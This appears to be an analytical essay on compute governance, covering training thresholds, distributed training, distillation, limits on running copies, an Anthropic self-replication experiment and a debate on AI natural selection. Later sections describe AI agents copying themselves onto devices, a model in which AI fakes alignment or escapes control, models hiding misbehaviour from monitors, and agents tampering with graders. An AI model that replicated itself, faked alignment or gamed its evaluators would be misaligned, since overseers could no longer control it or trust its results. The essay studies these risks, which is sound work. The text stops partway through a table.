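If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%. He also concludes that this strengthens the case for limiting research compute. The exponents are assumptions, though he says the main conclusion doesn't depend on that exact equation.

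Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would gain little from copying that design.

Researchers disagree even about how much the core methods have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the well-tuned transformer, better learning algorithms have probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. On that view, much of the sixfold annual gain in other estimates comes from better data, distillation and similar sources. This only partly strengthens the case for controls, because a developer can use better data and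 distillation too.

### Spreading a run over many sites

A developer might avoid attention by training in many small data centres instead of one large one, but the centres would have to exchange corrections to the model. For the example model, the corrections take up 60 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take eight minutes, while a training step may take only seconds.

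In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that greatly reduces the communication needed to train a model across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then combine their changes, and each continues from the result. In the original experiments, the sites communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training.

Covenant-72B was trained on computers that volunteers had connected over the internet. In March 2026, its developers described it as the largest such run so far. It has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ and about a thousandth of Grok 4's run. The gap may be closing, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that such runs were growing about twentyfold a year.

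Spreading a training run across many sites makes satellite images and electricity records less useful, but has much less effect on controls based on counting chips when companies sell them, because the run still needs as many chips. Rental is the greater weakness, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could fit into about 50 data centres with 750 H100s each, all just below the threshold in the November rule.

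BIS partly anticipated this by also applying the threshold to the total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites used for a joint training run might well count as linked. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows, and if 50 unrelated companies owned the sites, each would see only an ordinary customer with 750 chips.

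### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation is another shortcut. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

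The compute savings could be large, because a developer uses most of its research compute for things other than the final training run. A company that can see how a rival's model solves a problem may be able to skip many of the experiments that led to that solution.

Distillation can't easily replace pretraining. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 15 trillion used to train the example model. Those tokens aren't of much use unless the student starts from a capable base model, which someone has to pay to train. Anthropic concluded that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a company needs chips to exploit the outputs at scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Distillation also requires a teacher that has already been trained, so it is better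 for catching up than for overtaking.

The defence against distillation is to limit how a model's outputs are used, rather than to control training chips, but such limits are hard to enforce. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using outputs to train other models.

### How long would a successor be delayed?

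If controls hold a developer to 10²⁵ FLOP and the model it wants would take 10²⁶, the developer has to wait until training is ten times as efficient. That takes about 15 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, 25 months if it grows threefold, and about seven months if it grows sixtyfold.

The 15-month estimate assumes that the developer can copy everyone else's improvements. Suppose it had to find them alone and its research compute were also cut to a tenth. By Greenblatt's formula, its progress would slow to about 35% of the normal rate, and the 15 months would become three and a half years.

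A developer that always had a tenth of the compute of better-supplied developers would keep training successors but might never reach the frontier, because the others would have moved on by the time it caught up with their earlier models. Chip controls can therefore keep some developers away from the frontier, but only while the gap in compute lasts, and smuggling, distillation and Chinese-made chips all narrow it.

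### When the developer already has the chips

Controls on compute do little to restrain the leading AI companies. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run because its leaders wanted better security and alignment, not because anyone had withheld its chips. Its hardware limited the model's size but did not determine whether the model would be safe to train, or whether the chips should go to pretraining, reinforcement learning or paying customers.

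OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and therefore predicted ordinary text badly.

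Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead assess what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the research AI is doing, and would let outside evaluators see the company's internal processes.

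A regulator that could license training runs would also need this kind of evidence. It could tell the size of a run from an application to use 37,000 chips for 90 days, but it would still have to decide whether the developer was ready for the resulting model.

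## Can control of compute limit copies and variants?

Licensing every large training run would not give a government control over models that already exist. Someone who has a model's weights can start another copy in minutes and fine-tune it within a day, so preventing one more copy or variant depends mostly on controlling who has the weights. Control of compute is more useful for limiting how many copies run at once, because that depends on hardware.

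### Stopping one more copy

Guarding a closed model's file does more to prevent copies than controlling chips, because nobody can start a copy without the file, however many chips they own. A thief who has the file needs few chips by the standards of export controls. If the stolen model were the size of Kimi K3, Hyperstack's set-up of 32 H100s would run one copy, and a site just below the November export rule's threshold of about 760 H100s could run 23.

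Large models take longer to copy out of a data center. Some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At 8 bits each, five trillion parameters take up 5,000 GB, which would take 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 46 days. A security team would have much longer to notice it, but the limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

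Custody gets harder when a developer shares the file. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, using hardware that OpenAI doesn't operate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this may add around 25% to the compute OpenAI uses.

Without the file, outsiders can make a variant of a closed model only through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

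Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on any adequate computer. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small household computer with 4 GB of memory. The file took up 768 MB, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second while the computer kept doing its normal job. To prevent copies like this one, a government would have to control nearly every computer in the country.

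Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips, so a cloud provider could limit copies by refusing to host it. But the provider would have to know what its customer was running, and the customer could go to another provider or buy the chips. The last reliable chance to prevent copies of an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights.

### The cap on running copies

Every running copy takes up hardware, which gives a simple upper limit:

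copies running at once ≤ suitable hardware ÷ hardware per copy

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. It assumes new chips take three to six months to come into use, so the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was operating by then. The table uses 16 million and treats them all as actual H100s.

| Model | H100s per copy | Maximum number of copies |
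|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 500,000 |
| The example model with 30 billion weights, at 16 bits | 1 | 16 million |
| Gemma 4 31B, at 4 bits | A quarter | 64 million |

These figures are upper limits, since they assume that the world's AI chips do nothing else. With 12 million H100s, the limit for Kimi K3 falls to 375,000 copies. The limit on sessions is higher because each copy can handle many requests at once. If each of the 500,000 copies handled 49 simultaneous requests, as with Hyperstack's settings, the total would be 24.5 million.

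The table leaves out most of the hardware that can run small models, including home graphics cards and phones. It is also only a rough guide for large models, because Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by how many 8-bit operations they can perform, while a copy first needs enough memory. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), 50 of Nvidia's older A100s have the arithmetic capacity of about 16 H100s, but 4,000 GB of memory compared with 1,280 GB for the 16 H100s. A stock of older chips can therefore hold more copies than its H100 figure suggests, though each copy would run more slowly.

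Compute also limits how many copies a single company can run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is enough to run 53,000 copies of a model like Kimi K3, if OpenAI stopped all its research. A government that restricted a company's chips would therefore also restrict how many copies the company could run, whichever models it chose.

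The ceiling on copies keeps rising, however. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it could hold 1.5 million copies of Kimi K3. More recent figures from Epoch AI show that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. More efficient models also raise the ceiling. If a developer matched Kimi K3's abilities with a model that needed eight H100s, the same hardware could hold four times as many copies.

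Hardware limits the number of variants even less than the number of copies, because a variant that nobody is using needs only disk space. A rank-16 adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits, so a one-terabyte disk can hold more than 11,000 of them. Hardware still limits how much work all these variants can do at once.

### Why copies are easier to scatter than training runs

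Running copies don't need to communicate with one another. An operator can put 100 copies in 100 buildings and lose little except some efficiency in sharing out requests. In a training run, the chips have to combine their corrections, so scattering them wastes part of the work.

Rahman estimates how much by simulating a developer who trains a model in secret. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and the developer has about two years. The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches each target after losses from scattering. The last column gives the size of a well-designed single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

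| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one place (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Ten times the compute costs more than 100 times as much, and improves the model only as much as about three times the compute should. One reason is that the sites average their changes only occasionally. With thousands of versions of the model changing in different ways, the average loses much of what each has learned. Another reason is that a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

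Rahman draws the opposite conclusion from these results, that regulators should worry. Hidden hardware worth $31 million would be enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and few governments would notice 34 small sites. The estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is much less certain, since Rahman extrapolated it from experiments with at most 16 versions of a model. Training across scattered sites looks feasible well below the frontier but very expensive at the frontier.

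*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run across several cloud providers, and suggests that providers could detect this from traffic between the sites if they shared information. That may be hard, because the computers that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such methods keep improving, within a decade inspectors could lose the ability to find frontier training runs.

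Inspectors never had that ability with small running copies. Large copies are easier to find, but a rule that limits only computing power would miss some of them. For example, fifty A100s have less computing power than a limit of 16 H100s would allow, but enough memory for two sets of Kimi K3's weights. Rahman recommends that governments limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing power.

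### Why most fine-tuning escapes compute thresholds

Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half a million times less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest proposal Rahman knows of, by Scher and colleagues in 2025, is an international agreement that would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. That limit is still 5,500 times what the example takes. Someone could fine-tune the model on about 560 billion tokens without exceeding it, for around $220,000 in rented chips. The agreement would also let people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, enough to complete that run in seven months.

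A much lower threshold would cause other problems. One H100 performs 10¹⁹ operations in about eight hours, at the 35% utilisation used for the earlier cost estimates. A threshold at that level would cover the example, but also everyone else who rented one chip for a working day. The regulator couldn't tell from the number of operations whether they had trained a model, because using a model to answer questions for long enough takes just as many. Merging would still fall below this threshold, because it takes almost no arithmetic.

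Small changes also add up. A law can count all the compute that one developer uses for fine-tuning, as California's does. It is much harder to count the compute used by a series of strangers who each fine-tune the previous one's variant, and some lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. Post-training at a frontier company may use enough compute to cross a legal threshold, but very little other fine-tuning does.

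### Anthropic's self-replication study

So far, a person has started each copy. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments on whether open-weight models could start copies of themselves on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman, who work in a group at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, studied the parts of the problem separately.

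They first tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of the nine types they tried.

They also tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them, and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory. The connected boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

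The last test covered every step of replication. Zhou and Freeman put eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall and started an AI program on one of them. The program had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and get a model running there. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models can do it too.

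Models with up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps one at a time but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 82% of the time. A modest improvement in small models could therefore let them complete the whole task much more often. Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights.

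Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate.

The test was much easier than the real world. The researchers had left the machines open, with no login, so they describe the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. It directed the work from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The models it set up on the devices must have been smaller, so GLM-5.2 was starting copies of another model's weights. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

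Other tests show rapid progress. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found no credible threat of self-replication from five earlier frontier models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models in one test rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

### What a three-day doubling time means

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports their estimate that each copy would take a day or more to make. Starting from one copy, with a doubling time of three days, the number after t days is

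copies = 2^(t/3)

After 30 days that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Copies after 30 days | Days until two million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1 billion | 21 |
| 3 days | 1,024 | 63 |
| 7 days | 20 | 147 |

These figures assume that nobody removes any copies and that vulnerable devices never run out. In the row for one day, the devices would certainly run out first.

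With a doubling time of three days, the number of copies grows by 26% a day. If defenders removed 10% of them every day, there would be about 43 after 30 days instead of 1,024. Removing 21% a day would stop the growth, and removing more would make the number fall. Defenders would have to repair the devices as well as clean them, or another copy could infect them again.

Such a network has no central off switch, but internet providers could do a lot to contain it. The copies would send very large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Stanciuc reports that providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the affected customers. Anthropic also recommends making devices harder to take over, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

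Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million of them, mostly cheap TV boxes. Controls on AI chips would not help against such a network, because none of these devices contains an AI chip. Anthropic estimates that a network that large would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a nineteenth of the amount that requires a licence under the November export rule.

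That figure is also reassuring, since anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $2,600 a day. At 15 boxes per copy, two million TV boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of the model that Zhou and Freeman ran. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would together produce 52,000 tokens a second, an eighth of what OpenAI's agents averaged on the Navier–Stokes problem. Even that rate assumes the 15 boxes for each copy share a fast local network, and most homes don't have 15 TV boxes.

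### Too weak or too expensive?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected, Nolan reports, that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines were open. He is right that the experiment did not show an AI breaking out or deciding to copy itself. It tested whether an AI could copy itself when instructed to, and a person who wanted to release such a program could supply the instruction. The open machines are a more serious weakness, because they removed a step where real attempts might fail. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, according to The Dispute Index, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models acquire such abilities.

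Models that fit on cheap devices are still weak. Saxton's model passed six of eight simple checks. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, told it to refuse any other request, and asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. It produced the command anyway. The next larger model, with four billion parameters, needed about 3.6 GB of memory, but the computer had only 3 GB free. This was one evening's test of an older model, but it shows how little memory such devices have available.

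Larger models are more capable but much more expensive to host. At the rental price used earlier, a copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s costs about $2,100 a day, so a thousand copies would cost $2.1 million a day. Copies that no person was paying for would have to earn this money or steal the computing time. To earn it, they would have to compete with companies that run the same model more cheaply on bigger clusters or use better closed models. Each copy running on stolen time would use 32 expensive chips that someone else owns or is billed for, so the theft could be noticed.

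There is also little idle hardware for copies to run on, because owners of chips that could run a large model are usually already renting them out. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May 2026, and that Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

A capable model would have to be small to run on hardware where it could hide. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters. If a model with 30 billion matches it, as Zhou and Freeman expect, one copy will need only a good home graphics card instead of several data-centre chips. Copies would then cost far less to host, although a 4 GB TV box would still be too small to hold one.

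Defenders will also have better models by then, and they can run large ones in data centres, while the copies are limited to what fits on stolen devices. But better tools don't guarantee that anyone will repair a $55 TV box. Kimwolf spread to two million devices without a language model on any of them.

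## Do the three forms change the argument that AI evolves by natural selection?

Most computer viruses spread without evolving, because their copies are identical and selection has no differences to act on. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe them as a marginal case of natural selection. Their paper responds to Hendrycks, who expects AI to evolve much as organisms do. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher have since joined the dispute, and the participants often have different forms of reproduction in mind.

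### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. A system is selfish in his sense if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. He imagines companies giving their agents different rules. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also profit from breaking the law undetected. If it earns more, its owner will expand and competitors will copy the design.

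People still choose which agents to use, but Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines their choice, since a company losing customers has to adopt whatever keeps it in business. He writes that, on this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Anyone who accepts that natural selection acts on AI but calls its effect negligible would have to show that AI systems adapt slowly, that few different agents exist, and that they face little competition.

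Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders produced gentle dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating, so selection made those dogs less selfish. Boudry and Friederich think it matters who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated while people decide which of them breed. If the animals escape and choose their own mates, they go feral and blind selection takes over again.

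By this test, today's AI is domesticated. GPT-4, they note, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy, which gave rival airlines a strong reason to avoid similar failures. The example may not carry over to AI, because airline passengers can choose a safer airline, whereas an AI system could harm people who never chose to use it.

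### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguished a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites that nobody had designed.

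They think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Animal breeders select for traits such as fur colour or milk production, which don't affect the breeder's control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Anyone can also copy and alter open-weight models cheaply, and many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write. Imperfect control could make matters worse by favouring systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Their main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

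In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from many separate decisions by farmers and owners, with no central programme. Owners' different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks varied tastes would also make it harder for one selfish type of AI to take over. If a platform selects an AI for being addictive, the harm comes from people seeking profit, as it did with cigarettes. In a magazine version of the essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he repeats that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

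Boudry also denies that greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may have access to a bank account and a web browser.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry considers blind evolution of AI dangerous, thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned, and finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral. He expects this to lead to a long arms race between feral AI and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than to the end of humanity.

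In July Müller and colleagues replied that when the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst case. They added that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but said it could open the way to an ecosystem scenario. They did not return to the question of whether selection by many breeders still counts as breeding.

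### What selection acts on in machine learning

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that selection in machine learning acts on weights, architectures, training procedures and data, and that the criterion is task performance. Biological selection acts on whole organisms, based on whether they survive and reproduce. An animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, but a poor set of weights halfway through training is still useful because the next adjustment starts from it.

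Nothing in ordinary training rewards a system for staying in existence, and Drexler expects no built-in drive to survive. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites him in support. But Drexler doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He compares its development to the breeding of domestic animals and worries that developers will produce systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement. He also allows that reinforcement learning, imitation of human behaviour in the training text, or economic pressure could produce survival-oriented behaviour.

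Hendrycks's list covers what goes into variants and successors but leaves out the number of running copies. A chatbot that users grow fond of will get more copies and stay in service longer, even if nobody trains it again. Hendrycks expects people to protect AI systems that plead not to be switched off. A model's persistence can therefore affect which models are available as parents, even though persistence isn't part of the training objective.

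### Which form does each side have in mind?

Boudry and Friederich's best example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is about a successor. The open-weights objection from Müller and colleagues is about copies and variants, and their July evidence of self-replication is only about copies. Hendrycks's agents that edit themselves hundreds of times an hour would produce variants. Boudry and Friederich can be right that people firmly control how frontier successors are made, while Müller and colleagues are right that nobody controls how open-weight variants spread.

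Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which fits none of the three forms. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of the agent's software, and tests the new version on programming problems. This changes the agent's software but doesn't require any change to the language model's weights. Müller and colleagues see the process as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people chose the tests.

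| Form | Heritable variation | Who decides | Whose argument it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | None in the weights, though saved notes can differ | The developer, or anyone who has open weights | Boudry's on evolution, Müller's on control |
| Variant | A great deal | Many people, and occasionally an agent | Mostly Müller's |
| Successor | The largest changes, over few generations | A few companies, if the model is large | Boudry's on control, Hendrycks's on competition |

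### Copies spread without changing

Suppose a company runs 100 copies each of models A and B. Customers prefer A, so the company doubles the copies of A every month and keeps B at 100. After three months there are 800 copies of A, and its share has risen from 50% to 89%. Selection has changed the proportions of the two models, but A itself has not changed. If B disappears, no further selection can occur until someone makes a new model.

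The comparison with antibiotics also depends on variation. Suppose defenders hunt a million stray copies and, in each round, remove 99% of those they can detect. If all the copies are identical and the survivors were just lucky, the 10,000 left after one round are no harder to remove than the others were. But if 1,000 of the original million had a heritable difference that hid them from the defenders, the first round would leave 9,990 ordinary copies and all 1,000 hidden ones. A second round would leave about 100 ordinary copies and the same 1,000 hidden ones, raising the hidden type from 0.1% of the population to 91%.

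Self-copying therefore isn't enough for the ecosystem scenario that Müller and colleagues fear. The copies would also have to change and pass the changes on. They could do this by fine-tuning on stolen hardware, but full fine-tuning takes far more hardware than running the model. Saving notes requires much less. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models became better at setting up a model after earlier copies had left notes for them, even though the weights didn't change. An agent that copies its notes along with its weights can have descendants that differ from one another in heritable ways.

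### Variants have many breeders and no one in charge

Müller and colleagues' argument is strongest for fine-tuned variants, because anyone with a model's weights can alter them, and the changes are heritable. Boudry is right that people usually choose the results, since whoever fine-tunes an open-weight model decides what to aim for and which version to keep. But a breeder scenario, by definition, also requires control of reproduction, which is harder to find here. Each person controls the variants on their own machines, and the original developer can't stop any of them from spreading.

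Medieval farmers couldn't control their neighbours' crops either, so this point doesn't undermine Boudry's comparison. The larger difference is speed. A strange new wheat took years to spread from field to field, whereas thousands of people can download a new variant on the day of its release.

With many breeders, the preferences of a few can also prevail. Suppose 990 people each maintain a harmless variant, which gives rise to one new variant per round. Ten others each maintain a variant that evades content filters, and demand for these is so high that each gives rise to three. If every new variant replaces its parent, after five rounds there are 990 harmless variants and 2,430 that evade filters. People chose every variant, so Boudry could still call the process breeding, but most of the original breeders would have disliked the outcome and could not have prevented it.

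The Hugging Face data also count somewhat against Boudry's expectation that varied breeders will pull in different directions. Laufer and colleagues found that the labels on derived models drifted in common directions, for example towards permissive licences and English. These are only labels, and they show no drift towards selfishness, but they do show that thousands of people can push in the same direction without coordinating.

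In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent fine-tuned its own model for later instances of itself, and no person chose the variant. If such an agent could also copy itself to new machines, it would have both heritable variation and a way to spread. Selection would then depend on which variants spread fastest. That would be much closer to an ecosystem scenario than a single act of copying or fine-tuning.

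### Successors change most, but few people decide

Frontier successors do badly on two of Hendrycks's three tests for strong selection. Their generations are slow, taking three months to a year to train and deploy according to Lo and Zhao, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Successors also change in large, planned steps. Boudry and Friederich regard such steps as far from typical Darwinian evolution, which mostly proceeds by small variations.

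Competition, Hendrycks's remaining test, is strong, and the few people who decide may feel they have little choice. Yet Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run without a government order. A short delay by one company doesn't refute Hendrycks, but it shows that people still make the decision despite competition.

The objection about testing is most serious for successors, because all their weights are new. If a new model does something disastrous in one session out of a million, a developer who tests it in 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Every copy of the model will inherit the fault, and if the copies together serve 100 million sessions a day, it will occur about 100 times a day.

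A breeder who makes a mistake and then multiplies the result can create this danger without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders who didn't understand genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They deny only that such accidents would steadily push AI towards selfishness.

### A model of selection under human control

Boudry argues that deception harms an AI's chances of reproducing, because companies retrain models that deceive. But this applies only to deception the companies detect. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to examine what happens when people restrict the AI systems they consider harmful but sometimes misjudge them.

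The individual in their model is an instance, defined as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances. Instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to help people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to multiply.

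People can limit deployment, withhold computing resources or deny further training to instances that they judge self-directed. The model combines these measures into a replication penalty, π, which is the share of offspring that such an instance loses. If π is 0.3, an instance that would have had ten offspring has seven. If people never misjudge an instance, aligned instances leave more offspring than self-directed ones whenever π is greater than c, because an instance then loses more offspring by being restricted than by helping.

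With errors there are two other ways to succeed. A "display" type is self-directed but pays a cost, c_D, to look aligned. An "escape" type pays a cost, c_E, to multiply outside the channels that people control. If people misjudge a fraction ε of the other instances, growth per generation relative to an unrestricted self-directed instance is:

- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant (aligned under control): (1 − c)(1 − επ)
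- display: 1 − c_D
- escape: 1 − c_E

Lo and Zhao give an example with c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20:

| Type | Growth at π = 0.1 | Growth at π = 0.3 | Growth at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.91 (fastest) | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 (fastest) | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 (fastest) |
| Escape | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A penalty of 0.1 is too weak, because a self-directed instance loses less to restrictions than a compliant one spends on helping. A penalty of 0.9 fails for a different reason. One compliant instance in ten gets it by mistake and loses nearly all its offspring, while an instance that fakes good behaviour never gets it. Compliance wins only if

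c ÷ (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (the smaller of c_D and c_E, minus c) ÷ (ε(1 − c))

In the example, this range runs from 0.123 to 0.556. More errors shrink it from both ends. If people misjudged 25% of instances, the range would be only 0.19 to 0.22, and at 30% no penalty would work. Better evaluation may therefore help more than harsher restrictions.

Lo and Zhao mention real behaviour that resembles display and escape. When developers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, the models began to conceal it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, many of the actions taken by about 1,200 agents were attempts to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The penalised models are the closer match, since training changed their weights. The OpenAI case shows that agents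 can do such things, but it doesn't show lineages evolving over generations.

### What happens when the restrictions end

Penalties affect which types are common, but they don't remove the growth disadvantage of being aligned. Once the penalties end, aligned instances still have this disadvantage, while self-directed ones multiply freely. Suppose helping people leaves an instance with 5% fewer descendants per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If people reward both types equally, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls over that time to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value.

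Alignment can last if people continue to favour it. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them, and people could restore the helpful ones first. Helping would then work like insurance, but if failures are rare, selection supports only a limited amount of helping. If such failures occur in 2% of generations, helping reduces fitness by 10%, and people restore helpful instances without error, selection favours aligned behaviour in 20% of instances. That figure assumes that the lineage can't restore itself and that people offer no other rewards.

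The decline can also be slow enough to mislead. In simulations where people continued to favour aligned instances after failures, the average aligned share was still at least 87% one human generation after restrictions ended, but in the long run it fell to between 20% and 48%, depending on the assumptions.

### Matching the restrictions to the three forms

Lo and Zhao use a single penalty, but the restrictions it stands for affect the three forms differently:

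| Restriction | Form it mainly limits | Where it is weak |
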